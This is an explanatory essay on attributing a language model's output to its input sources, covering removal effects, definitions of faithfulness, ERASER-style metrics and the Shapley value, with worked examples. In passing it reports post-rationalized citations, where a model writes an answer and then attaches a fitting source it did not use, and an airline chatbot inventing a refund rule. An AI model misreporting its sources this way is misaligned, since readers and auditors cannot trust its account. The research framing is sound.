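# When is the attribution of a model's output to its inputs faithful, and when does influence explain?

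## What does it mean to attribute an output to a source?

Source attribution is the task of identifying which parts of a language model's input are responsible for its output. The question comes up mostly when a model answers from supplied text. In retrieval-augmented generation, for instance, a search assistant retrieves a few documents, places them before the user's question, and has a model write an answer from them. The answer usually comes with citations, and a reader who opens one would like to know whether the answer came from that document.

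Research on attribution is young and its vocabulary is unsettled. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveys 134 papers on generating text with evidence. Of these, 75% refer to citing, 62% to attributing and 13% to quoting, often for much the same work. The question "where did this come from?" is also ambiguous. Someone who asks it may want a source that supports the claim, the source that changed the output, or the source the model relied on.

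### How a model assigns a probability to a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write a response, it picks one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and repeats.

The same procedure can score a response that already exists. One feeds the model the context, the question and the finished response, and reads off the probability it gives to each response token in turn. The product of these numbers is the probability of the whole response. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, who introduced the problem under the name "context attribution", write C for the context, Q for the question and R for a response with tokens r₁ to rₘ:

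p(R | C, Q) = p(r₁ | C, Q) × p(r₂ | C, Q, r₁) × … × p(rₘ | C, Q, r₁, …, rₘ₋₁)

If a model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the answer's probability is their product, 0.684. This product is tiny for long responses, so researchers often take its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. To attribute one sentence of a long response, they multiply only the probabilities of that sentence's tokens and keep the earlier part of the response as context.

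A probability-based attribution score applies to an exact string of words. Suppose a model gives the moon's diameter as "3,475 kilometers", but without a certain source it would have answered "3,475,000 meters". Removing the source may greatly lower the probability of the original string, although the claim is the same. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses this example in discussing training data and proposes comparing meanings instead, so that a source counts only if the output without it no longer states the original claim. The source would then count if removing it changed the answer to "At least 3,000 kilometers", but not if it changed only the units. Most work on context attribution still uses probabilities, because they capture small shifts that don't change the written answer.

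### What counts as a source, and how to take one away

A source is any part of the input, of any size, to which an output may be attributed. In the survey by Schreieder and colleagues, 43% of studies cite whole documents, 40% cite paragraphs, 12% cite sentences, and 2% cite single tokens. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly use sentences. A source can be evidence, but it can also be a user's suggestion, a worked example in the prompt, or an instruction. For example, Worledge and colleagues split one prompt about lunar phases and eclipses into the questions themselves and the request "Explain like I'm five". In *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), the sources for a final answer can even be sentences from the model's own intermediate reasoning.

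The usual way to find out what a source does is to remove it and see what changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, trace this idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares a case where a factor is present with one that is otherwise alike but lacks it. They show that 26 existing methods for explaining model predictions share this principle and differ in three choices: how to remove a part of the input, which behavior of the model to measure, and how to summarize the results as a score for each part.

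The first choice, how to remove a source, is difficult for images because a classifier needs a value for every pixel. "Removing" a patch therefore means setting it to zero, blurring it or averaging over other values it might have had. Removal is easier with text, since a prompt can be shortened. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete a source's tokens, and mention a placeholder as the other option. But deletion can leave a pronoun in the next sentence without its referent, and a placeholder adds new words. Some newer methods need to weaken a source without removing it, and Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) report in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* that there is no agreed procedure for this.

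Once these choices are made, one function can describe the model's behavior on every selection of sources. Let N be the set of all sources in the input and S any subset of N. The value function v(S) is the model's probability for the fixed output when only the sources in S are present. Other scores can replace the probability. *Shapley Context Pruning* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to estimate how useful a set of sentences is for answering a question, and uses that estimate as v. This kind of function comes from cooperative game theory, where v gives the worth of each coalition of players.

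The removal effect of a source i is the change in v when i goes and everything else stays:

removal effect of i = v(N) − v(N without i)

The removal effect of source i, also called the leave-one-out effect, compares the model's output on the full input with its output on the input without i. A set of n sources has 2ⁿ subsets, and the n removal effects together use only n + 1 of them, the full set and the n subsets that each lack one source.

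### Two documents that give the same answer

In this invented example, a user asks a question, and the input contains two documents, A and B, that each state the answer. The output under study is that answer.

| Sources present | v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 0.05 |
| A only | 0.95 |
| B only | 0.95 |
| A and B | 0.97 |

Removing document A but keeping B lowers the probability from 0.97 to 0.95, so A's removal effect is 0.02. B's is the same. Removing both lowers the probability to 0.05, a drop of 0.92, although the two individual effects add up to only 0.04. Someone who looked only at the individual effects would conclude that neither document matters much. They would also find it hard to tell A from a document on an unrelated subject, whose removal effect would be near zero too.

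Changing the scale changes the numbers but not the pattern. Removing one document lowers the natural logarithm of the probability by about 0.02, and removing both lowers it by about 2.97. On the log-odds scale, log(p/(1−p)), which Cohen-Wang and colleagues prefer for fitting their scores, the drops are about 0.53 and 6.42. The pattern does change if we change what counts as a source. If A and B are two paragraphs of one file, and the file is the source, its removal effect is 0.92.

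This situation is common. Documents that a search engine retrieves for a single query tend to overlap in content, as *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) points out in criticizing a method that assumes they are independent. Chen and colleagues report that leave-one-out scoring gives duplicated sentences scores near zero. Other ways to summarize the same four values, such as the Shapley value, divide the credit differently.

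### Support, change and reliance

Worledge and colleagues noticed that two research communities were using "attribution" for different relations, and named each one. Corroborative attribution looks for sources that support a claim. A source may contain the claim word for word, paraphrase it, or logically imply it. Whether it supports the claim doesn't depend on how the output was produced. For example, an encyclopedia entry that gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers supports that answer whether a model or a person wrote it, even if the entry was not in the input.

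Contributive attribution means finding the sources that affected a particular model's output. Worledge and colleagues first define it for training data, by comparing the model with one trained without the source. In an appendix, they extend it to the prompt, by comparing the output with what the model would have written without the source. Two models given the same documents could write the same sentence but have different contributing sources.

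A source can contribute to an output without supporting it, and the reverse also happens. Suppose a document gives the moon's radius as 1,737 kilometers and a model reports 1,737 kilometers as the diameter. A search for support would find nothing in the document, but removing the document would probably remove the wrong figure too. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a similar misreading to explain why they study contribution, since tracing it leads to the passage where the error started. Conversely, B in the two-document example fully supports the answer but has a removal effect of 0.02.

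That example also shows why two relations are not enough. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe contributive attribution as finding the sources that cause a statement, and they reason that if a source led to a response, removing it should substantially affect the response. This is reasonable when only one source contains the answer, but it fails for A and B, which both contain it. One model might copy the answer from the first document that contains it, while another combines evidence from all documents. Both could produce exactly the four values in the table, even though the answer came from A alone in the first model and from both documents in the second. The value function cannot distinguish the two models because it records only the inputs and the probability of the output.

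Reliance, meaning what the model drew on in the computation that actually took place, is therefore a separate question. A faithful attribution, meaning one that is true of that computation, would name document A for the first model and both documents for the second. Conversely, deleting "Explain like I'm five" from a prompt may alter nearly every word of the response, even though none of its facts came from that request.

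### The forms an attribution takes

Some attribution scores measure what changes when sources are removed. The simplest is the removal effect, and *ContextCite* gives a more elaborate one. It deletes random selections of sentences, records the probability of the original response each time, and fits a linear formula whose weights serve as the scores.

Other attributions are scores taken from inside the model. A gradient measures how fast the response's probability changes with small changes to the numbers that represent each input token. Attention weights set how much the model draws on each earlier position as it processes a token. A probe is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. These methods examine the computation itself, so they seem better suited to measuring reliance, but a large weight at some position does not show that the answer depended on it.

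Most people encounter attribution as a citation that the model writes itself, usually as a marker in the running text. Schreieder and colleagues found in-line citations in 62% of the studies they reviewed. Some systems produce citations that look the same on the page, but they write the answer first and then run a separate search for documents that match it. Such a citation can only indicate that the document supports the answer, because the document was not in the model's input when it wrote the answer.

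Outsiders often have little evidence of a model's sources besides its citations. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that commercial models available only through an API typically do not expose attention weights or the probabilities for a fixed response, which rules out most of the scoring methods. But a citation can be accurate about what a document says even if the model did not use that document. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) puts the share of such citations at roughly one in seven on questions based on Wikipedia.

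### Knowledge in the weights

An answer can also come from the model's weights, the numerical parameters that define it, rather than from the input. The weights store many facts from training, and the model can state them with no document present. The value v(none) gives some idea of how readily it can do so for a given answer. In the two-document example it is 0.05, so the model would hardly have produced the answer unaided. For the capital of Germany it might be 0.96. A document naming Berlin could then raise the probability by at most 0.04, whether or not the model took the answer from it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses the same question to show that the reader sees the same answer and citation whether the model used the document or not.

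Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested how attribution scores behave when a model has already learned some of the passages in its prompt. They trained three models further on a set of cybersecurity texts, then gave them questions with six passages each, three from those texts and three from a set the models had not seen in that training. For three of the four scoring methods, scores shifted downward once the weights held the material. They also adapted all four methods to label each passage as new or already learned, and accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. The labels record what the weights could have supplied, which may differ from what the model used on a given question. Still, a low score could mean at least two things. The passage may be irrelevant, or the model may have been able to answer without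 it, because what it learned in training remains in the weights when the passage is deleted from the prompt.

Internal activations can help distinguish outputs drawn from the context from those drawn from the model's memory. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) built prompts in which a name was available only from the passage or only from the model's weights. A probe on the activations distinguished the two cases with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) of up to 0.96. Classifiers given only the passage text scored about 0.65 to 0.68. However, the probe cannot identify which of two documents the model used.

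### What a reader learns from checking a citation

Brink and colleagues open with a dispute in which Air Canada was liable for false information from its chatbot. In their retelling, a traveler asks whether a bereavement fare is available and is told that there are 90 days to claim it, under a rule that never existed. Suppose the answer had cited the airline's policy page. The traveler needs to know whether the page grants the 90 days. If it does, the claim is safe to act on, wherever the model got it. The engineer who has to stop a wrong answer from recurring needs to find the text that changed the output, which may be an outdated notice or a misread sentence that doesn't support the answer. The airline's compliance officer needs to know whether the chatbot relies on the policy page, because if it answers from its weights, it may keep promising 90 days after the policy changes. Finding the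 rule on the page settles the traveler's question, but it is almost no evidence that the chatbot relies on the page.

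## What would make an attribution faithful to the computation?

An attribution is faithful if it is true of the computation that produced the output. This is hard to test because the computation is a very long series of arithmetic operations, while the attribution may be only the number of a document. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) reviewed over 110 methods for explaining the predictions of language-processing models and found that the field has no consistent formal definition of faithfulness. Researchers tend to define it by whatever test they run, so their findings often conflict.

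### Faithful versus convincing

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Earlier work often confused the two. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may act on reasons that had no part in the prediction.

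Faithfulness and plausibility can each exist without the other. Lyu and colleagues point out that a copy of all the model's weights would be a perfectly faithful explanation that nobody could use. If readers were asked which parts of the input they would have relied on, and then given their own answers as the explanation, they would find it entirely plausible, but it would have nothing to do with the model.

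People can't judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because if they already knew how the model reached its answer, they wouldn't need the explanation. The correct answers in a dataset don't help either, because a faithful explanation also has to cover the model's mistakes. An explanation's usefulness is also poor evidence that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explanation system that highlights random content words in the input when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon get better at spotting wrong predictions, even though the highlighted text played no special role in producing any of the predictions.

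An odd-looking explanation is just as hard to interpret. Suppose an explanation attributes a model's classification of a film review to the words "the" and "a". The explanation may be wrong, or the model may rely on those words, perhaps because of an accidental pattern in its training data.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that faithfulness comes in degrees. Because an explanation simplifies, it will misrepresent what the model did on some inputs, and one such input is enough to show that a method is not strictly faithful. They thought the growing literature of such refutations was unproductive. They proposed asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given kind of input, and whether that is enough for the purpose at hand. They left it to others to define formal criteria.

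### Definitions based on rerunning the model

Most attempts to put a number on faithfulness run the model again on a changed input. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that justify each answer. Comparing a model's chosen passages with the marked ones measures plausibility. For faithfulness, they proposed two other measures. If R is the set of sources that an attribution names, and v is the model's probability for its original prediction, then:

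comprehensiveness of R = v(N) − v(N without R)

sufficiency of R = v(N) − v(R)

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the output's probability when the named sources are removed and everything else is kept. A large drop suggests that those sources mattered. Sufficiency is the drop when only the named sources are kept, so a small drop is better.

In the two-document example, where A and B both state the answer, an attribution to A alone has a comprehensiveness of 0.02 and a sufficiency of 0.02. The model can answer from A alone, but it can also answer from what remains when A is removed. An attribution to both documents has a comprehensiveness of 0.92 and a sufficiency of 0, the best possible scores on both measures. However, neither measure penalizes including irrelevant documents. If the input also contained a document C that never affected the probability, an attribution to A, B and C would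 get the same two scores. The measures therefore need a separate rule that favors short lists.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, replace the two numbers with a yes-or-no question about each source. They study self-attribution, in which the model states what its answer depended on, and they require it to name a piece of information if and only if that piece was influential. To decide whether a piece s was influential, they record the model's answer with everything present, then remove s and sample four new answers. They define c as the number of new answers that match the answer s points to.

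- The piece is influential if the original answer matches the one s points to and c is 0 or 1.
- It is non-influential if the original answer doesn't match, or if c is 3 or 4.
- If the original answer matches and c is 2, they leave the piece unscored.

A model can then err by omitting an influential piece or by crediting a non-influential one. Balanced accuracy accounts for both errors by averaging the share of influential pieces that the model names and the share of non-influential pieces that it leaves out. A model that cites every piece, or none, scores 0.50.

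The "only if" half of the requirement matters most when a model agrees with a user. The agreement is a second opinion if the model would have given the same answer without the user's suggestion, but it adds no evidence if the model gave the answer only because the user suggested it. A statement that attributes the answer to the user's suggestion in both cases hides this difference.

In the two-document example, the model still gives the answer with probability 0.95 when A is removed, so at least three of four samples will match it about 98.6% of the time. Under this definition, A will almost certainly count as non-influential, and so will B. The accurate self-attribution is therefore "none", although the model would give this answer only 5% of the time without the documents. Zhou and colleagues want users to learn from the statement whether an answer is the model's own or borrowed, but here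 it would mislead them. Their tests don't have this problem because whenever they supply several pieces of information, the pieces support conflicting answers. They state that they measure "dependence, not internal reliance", and that information which merely reinforces an answer counts as non-influential.

A third proposal judges attribution scores by what they predict. It comes from the company Guide Labs, in a paper by Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They score each input token i by its removal effect:

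αᵢ = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x without i)

where ℓ is the logit of the output token, the raw score that the model computes before converting scores into probabilities. "Without i" means that a stand-in for absence, the baseline, takes the token's place. They then call an attribution faithful relative to a particular model, a set of permitted interventions and a tolerance ξ. The first condition is agreement. For every permitted intervention, the change that the scores predict must lie close to the change that occurs:

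|observed change in ℓ − predicted change in ℓ| ≤ ξ

The prediction has to come from the scores alone, without running the model on the changed input.

Whether scores satisfy agreement depends on which interventions the set includes. If the set only includes removing one document at a time, the removal effects of 0.02 and 0.02 satisfy agreement perfectly. (These are probabilities, but logits behave the same way here.) If it also includes removing both, and we predict by adding the scores, the prediction is 0.04 but the observed drop is 0.92. Even the best pair of scores, about 0.31 for each document, gives predictions that are off by about 0.29 for every removal. Reducing the error requires giving the pair of documents its own score or accepting a narrower set of interventions.

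### How to make a missing token familiar

The second condition set by Madsen, Ismail and colleagues is validity, which means that training must have included the changed inputs or prepared the model for them. Otherwise the output may change because the input is unlike the training data, regardless of what the removed token contributed.

An earlier version of this idea appears in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023). They worked with RoBERTa, which learns by predicting words hidden behind a mask symbol. Such models are usually trained with only 12% or 15% of tokens masked, but a removal test may mask any share of the text, up to all of it. So during fine-tuning (further training on a specific task), they masked randomly chosen tokens in each example, at a rate drawn between 0% and 100%. They left half of each batch unmasked so that the model would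 still perform normally on complete text. To check that the masked test inputs were not unusual for the model, they used a statistical test to compare its internal activations on those inputs with its activations on randomly masked validation inputs.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar count an explanation as faithful if masking its top-ranked tokens hurts performance more than masking random ones. They mask a few tokens at a time and recompute the ranking after each round, because masking one of two redundant words makes the other more important. The same happens with documents, where removing document B has an effect of 0.02 while document A is present and 0.90 once A is gone.

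Guide Labs moved this masking from fine-tuning into pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns language. Its model Steerling-8B, released in February 2026, has eight billion parameters and is a diffusion language model, which means that it generates text by filling in masked positions instead of always predicting the next token. Training works as follows:

1. The training program divides a text into blocks and draws a separate masking rate between 0 and 1 for each block.
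2. Within a block, it replaces each token with the mask token with that probability.
3. The model assigns probabilities to the original tokens at the masked positions, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the average of −log p(original token | masked text).

Each block has its own masking rate, so a nearly blank passage can appear beside a nearly complete one. After many such examples, the model has learned to treat the mask token as "no information at this position", which Madsen, Ismail and colleagues call a trained absence baseline. Padding or a vector of zeros can replace a word in the input to an ordinary next-token model, but the model was never trained to treat either as a missing word. Removing a whole document is less of a problem, since what remains is still an ordinary prompt.

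To score the input, the team doesn't mask tokens one by one. It uses Integrated Gradients, which moves a token's vector in S small steps from the mask vector to the real one and averages how strongly the logit responds:

φ(i) = (1/S) × Σₛ (Tᵢ − T_mask) · ∇ℓ(Tₛ), where Tₛ = T_mask + (s/S)(Tᵢ − T_mask)

Here Tᵢ is the vector of the real token, T_mask is the vector of the mask token, and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the logit. The masking procedure produces only real tokens and masks, so the model was trained on the two ends of the path between these vectors but not on the points in between, which are blends of the two. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues nevertheless describe the path as made up of states the model was trained on.

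Even if a model handles masked inputs well, its attribution scores may not match the effect of masking a token. The same paper faults gradient methods because a gradient measures the response to a tiny change, while people usually want to know what happens when a word is removed. Averaging gradients along the path should narrow that gap. But the four interpretability metrics the team tracks as its models grow all concern internal concepts, and none compares a token's score with the effect of masking it. So there is a good case that Steerling-8B can handle missing tokens, but less evidence that its input scores predict the effect of removing them.

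Guide Labs' announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), says that the model can trace any token it generates to the prompt, to concepts and to its training data. These are different relations. For training data, the paper claims only to retrieve passages similar to the output, and it explicitly does not claim that those passages influenced the output.

### Definitions that concern the internal route

Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness by the model's "true reasoning process", meaning how it produced the output. They noticed that many tests avoid looking inside the model by assuming that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They state this assumption without defending it, and Lyu and colleagues reject it. Different sorting algorithms use different steps to get the same result from the same list, and it would be odd to insist that they all have the same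 explanation. A single model can also reason differently about similar inputs. For example, it might recognize one photograph of a cat by the shape of the body and a nearly identical one by the shape of the ears.

Wallat and colleagues wrote their definition specifically for citations. A citation links a generated statement s to a document a, and it is faithful if:

- a was among the documents retrieved as context,
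- a supports s, and
- a causally affected s.

The second requirement, support, makes this definition stricter than the others. If a model misreads a document and reports the moon's radius as its diameter, citing that document can't be faithful in this sense, though attributing the answer to it would be faithful by Jacovi and Goldberg's standard. Requiring support makes sense for citations, because readers expect a cited document to back the claim, but it makes less sense for tracing an error.

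The third requirement is the difficult one, because it doesn't specify what counts as a causal effect when either of two documents alone would have been enough. Wallat and colleagues concede that their definition is somewhat abstract and add two conditions that any faithful citation should meet. First, if the relevant information in the cited document is altered, the model should either produce a different statement or reach the same one from another document or its memory. Second, adding irrelevant documents should not change the citation if the answer stays the same.

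The first condition distinguishes the two models from the previous section, one that copies its answer from A and one that combines both documents. If we delete the answer from A, the copying model uses B instead. It gives the same output but reaches it differently, so a citation of A passes. If we delete the answer from B, the model still copies the same answer from A, so a citation of B fails. In the combining model, either deletion changes the evidence behind the answer, so both citations pass.

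After a deletion, we can see this difference only by looking inside the model, but replacing the answer may reveal it from the outputs alone. If we change the answer in A, the copying model will repeat the new answer, whereas the same change in B won't affect the model's output. Removal values therefore describe only part of a model's behavior, and a definition that allows more kinds of edit can more closely reflect the route the computation takes.

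The second condition is easier to test, and Wallat and colleagues base their experiment on it. They look for post-rationalization, in which a model produces an answer first and then attaches a citation that fits. They acknowledge that the test assumes the extra documents don't change the model's internal workings, but they did not check this.

In the Guide Labs paper, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable only if it meets three conditions in addition to agreement and validity. Nativeness requires that the things named in an attribution be part of the computation that produces the output. Interpretation requires that their descriptions be accurate, so a variable labeled "sports" that also carries information about gender would fail. Coverage requires that the things named account for at least a fraction ζ of the prediction and that the remainder be reported.

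They designed these conditions mainly for concepts. Just before the output, Steerling-8B rewrites its internal state as a sum of labeled concepts, unlabeled concepts and a remainder, so that the logit splits exactly:

ℓ = Σ φ(c) + ρ

where φ(c) is the contribution of concept c and ρ is the unexplained remainder. They measure coverage as the share of the total, taken in absolute values, that comes from concepts. For this last step of the computation, the attribution describes the actual route, because the model produces its output by adding up these very terms.

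The conditions are much less informative when applied to documents. B satisfies nativeness because the copying model processes every token of B, even though it takes nothing from them. Coverage is more informative. The two removal effects add up to only about 4% of what the documents contribute together, so a list of removal effects would fail any reasonable coverage threshold.

Some systems try to guarantee faithfulness by design. DeYoung and colleagues describe pairs of models in which the first selects passages and the second sees only those passages, and they regard the resulting explanations as faithful by construction. The second model cannot have used a passage it never received, but the first model read everything, and a rejected passage may have influenced what it selected. If the first model selects more than one passage, we also can't tell from the selection which of them the second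 model used. Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing, and note that researchers once described attention weights this way before later work cast doubt on the claim.

### How the definitions judge the two documents

The table applies each definition to the copying model and the combining model. For the agreement row, the permitted interventions are single removals.

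| Definition | Faithful to | Copying model | Combining model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate account of the reasoning process | internal route | A | A and B |
| In context, supporting and causal | both | A | A and B |
| Comprehensive and sufficient | input-output behavior | A and B | A and B |
| Named if and only if the answer depends on it | input-output behavior | none | none |
| Agreement and validity | input-output behavior | 0.02 each | 0.02 each |
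| The same, with nativeness and coverage | both | fails coverage | fails coverage |

The verdicts in the second row depend on reading "causal" as referring to the process that took place. If "causal" instead means that removing the document would change the answer, the verdict becomes "none" for both models.

The three definitions based only on behavior cannot distinguish the models here. They also disagree with one another, because they apply to different questions. An archivist who wants to know whether deleting A would change the answer should accept "none", because the answer would stay the same. Someone choosing a set of documents that fully accounts for the answer should accept "A and B". An auditor who wants to know which document the copying model took its answer from should accept neither.

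### Can anyone check a definition without knowing the true reasons?

Nobody has a list of the true reasons behind a model's outputs, as Madsen, Reddy and Chandar accept. Wallat and colleagues name this lack of ground truth as a main obstacle to measuring faithful citation. Lyu and colleagues add that removal tests are partly circular. These tests remove sources and compare the effects with an attribution's scores. Because they use removal effects as the ground truth, they favor attribution methods that also work by removal. Checking the test itself would require explanations already known to be faithful, and having those would make the test largely unnecessary.

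The objection is weak against definitions based on behavior, because we can test whether an answer depends on a document, in Zhou and colleagues' sense, by running the model again. It is much stronger against claims about the route the model took to its answer, because the true route is hidden.

Researchers usually respond by planting a cause in the data. Lyu and colleagues describe an example with film reviews. Researchers first assign the labels "positive" and "negative" at random, so that nothing in the original text predicts them. Then they change every article to "the" in the reviews labeled positive and to "a" in the rest. A model trained on these reviews can beat chance only by using the articles, so a faithful explanation has to point to them. Brink and colleagues apply a similar idea to documents, using prompts that contain a name the model could have found only in the passage.

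Planting a single cause doesn't test the difficult case. If we plant the same invented fact in both A and B, we know that the answer came from the documents, but not from which one. To find out, we need a model whose workings we know completely. Lyu and colleagues mention decision trees and other transparent models as a second source of ground truth. We could write the copying model and the combining model as short programs, so that the true attribution would be A for the first and both A and B for the second. Any method that uses only the removal values must be wrong about at least one of them.

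The reply therefore works only for cases that someone has built. Lyu and colleagues treat success on planted causes as necessary but not sufficient, because the constructed setups are simpler than real ones. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar cite earlier work with planted features, which concluded that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task. For example, a method that finds the planted articles in film reviews may still miss the document that influenced a chatbot's answer.

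## Which axioms should attribution scores satisfy, and what do they settle?

An axiom for attribution is a condition that scores should meet for every model and every input. Axioms are appealing because researchers can check them mathematically without knowing a model's true reasons. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) turned to axioms because they could think of no experiment that would show whether a strange result came from the model, the attribution method or the altered inputs. They borrowed most of their axioms from economics, where similar conditions govern how participants in a project should share its cost.

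### The axioms

Write φᵢ for the score of source i. The value function v(S) and the full set of sources N are as before.

Completeness, which game theorists call efficiency, means that the scores add up to the whole difference between the real input and the baseline:

Σ φᵢ = v(N) − v(none)

This axiom is meant to ensure that an account of the output leaves nothing out and counts nothing twice. Removal effects violate it, since in the two-document example they add up to 0.04 instead of 0.92. The sum can also be too large. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) describes an output worth 1 that appears only when two features are both present. Removing either feature eliminates the output, so each has a removal effect of 1 and the sum is 2.

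The dummy axiom gives a score of zero to a source that never makes a difference:

if v(S with i) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ = 0

Dividing the total equally among all sources satisfies completeness but violates the dummy axiom, because an irrelevant document gets the same share as the others.

Sundararajan and colleagues call the dummy axiom sensitivity (b). Their sensitivity (a) covers the opposite error by requiring a nonzero score for a feature when the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and give different outputs. Plain gradients violate sensitivity (a), as an example below shows. Completeness alone doesn't guarantee sensitivity (a), as Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*. A complete method could still assign the whole difference in output to a feature that hadn't changed.

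Symmetry means that interchangeable sources get equal scores:

if v(S with i) = v(S with j) for every S that contains neither, then φᵢ = φⱼ

Suppose we add documents in the order of the prompt and credit each with the change it makes. In the two-document example, A gets 0.90 and B gets 0.02, which violates symmetry because the value function treats them alike. But the copying model takes its answer from the first document that contains it, so for that model these scores are more accurate than equal scores would be. Symmetry is a sensible rule for sharing credit, but it can conflict with faithfulness to the computation.

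Linearity applies when one value function is a weighted sum of two others:

φᵢ(a·v + b·w) = a·φᵢ(v) + b·φᵢ(w)

Linearity requires that if a system averages the probabilities from two models, a source's score for the system is the average of its scores for the two models. Dividing the total in proportion to removal effects violates this axiom. Suppose that A alone produces an output worth 1 in one model, while another model needs both A and B to produce it. The proportional rule gives A and B scores of 1 and 0 in the first model and ½ each in the second, so linearity requires scores of 1.5 and 0.5 for the sum of the two. But in the summed value function the removal effects are 2 and 1 and the total is 2, so the rule gives 1.33 and 0.67. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) defends linearity by arguing that attribution forces a function into a sum,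 so it should preserve any sums already there. This argument is weaker than those for the other axioms because it concerns the form of an explanation more than responsibility.

Implementation invariance means that two models with the same output on every input receive the same attributions:

if f(x) = g(x) for every x, then φᵢ(x, f) = φᵢ(x, g)

The reason for requiring implementation invariance is that different weights can compute the same function, and chance during training may decide which weights a model ends up with. DeepLift and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which pass the output score back through the network one layer at a time, violate this axiom. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate the problem with the product x₁x₂x₃, where all three features are 1 and the baseline is 0. Splitting the credit one multiplication at a time gives ¼, ¼ and ½ if the program computes (x₁x₂)x₃, but ½,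 ¼ and ¼ if it computes x₁(x₂x₃).

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) observe in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that implementation invariance is a pointless condition for methods that use only the model's function, since they cannot violate it. Any score computed from v alone therefore satisfies it, but also ignores how the model reached its output.

### The Shapley value

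Lloyd Shapley introduced his value in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members. For n sources, it is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of sources in S. The factor in front is the share of all n! orderings in which exactly the sources in S come before i. The sum is therefore the average change in v when we add i, taken over all orders in which we could add the sources one at a time.

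Two documents can be added in only two orders. Adding A first raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.95, a change of 0.90. Adding A second raises it from 0.95 to 0.97, a change of 0.02. A's Shapley value is the average of these changes, 0.46. B's is also 0.46, and the two add up to 0.92, as completeness requires.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies completeness, the dummy axiom, symmetry and linearity for every value function. The proof builds complicated value functions out of simple ones:

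1. For any non-empty set T of sources, take the function that equals c when all of T is present and 0 otherwise.
2. Sources outside T never matter here, so the dummy axiom gives them zero. Sources inside T are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal scores, and completeness makes each score c/|T|.
3. Every value function is v(none) plus a sum of such simple functions, one for each T, and only one choice of the weights c works. To find the weight for T, take v(T) − v(none) and subtract the weights of all smaller non-empty sets inside T.
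4. By linearity, the score of source i is the sum of c/|T| over all the sets T that contain i.

These steps leave no choice, so at most one rule can satisfy all four axioms, and the Shapley value does. In the two-document example, the weights are 0.90 for A, 0.90 for B and −0.88 for the pair. The pair's weight is negative because each document adds little once the other is present. A's score is 0.90 − 0.44 = 0.46, as before.

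### Equal scores for opposite cases

Now suppose that the answer requires both documents, and neither helps without the other. Document A names the director of a film, document B gives that director's birthplace, and the user asks where the film's director was born.

| | Either document is enough | The answer requires both |
|---|---|---|
| v(none) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| v(A) | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| v(B) | 0.95 | 0.05 |
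| v(A and B) | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Shapley value of each document | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Removal effect of each document | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| Weight of the pair | −0.88 | 0.92 |

The Shapley values are the same in both columns. Completeness fixes their sum at 0.92 and symmetry divides it in half, so every method that satisfies these two axioms gives 0.46. But deleting document A would barely affect the answer in one case and would eliminate it in the other. A score of 0.46 is therefore not enough to determine what would happen without the document, or whether the model could have produced the answer from that document alone.

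Reporting the removal effect beside the Shapley value shows whether two documents duplicate or complement each other. The weight of the pair also shows this, because it is negative for duplicates and positive for complements. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026) compares search systems using a similar quantity with the opposite sign, so positive values mean redundancy.

Equal scores may be appropriate if the purpose is payment. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) applies the axioms to sharing revenue among the documents behind a summary. *MaxShapley* (2025) does something similar for search engines that write answers. It breaks an answer into key points, rates how well each source supports each point, and values a set of sources by the best support it contains for each point. The resulting scores satisfy Shapley's axioms, but the axioms constrain only how a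 method divides v. Because v here measures support rather than influence, a document that the model ignored can still earn a share.

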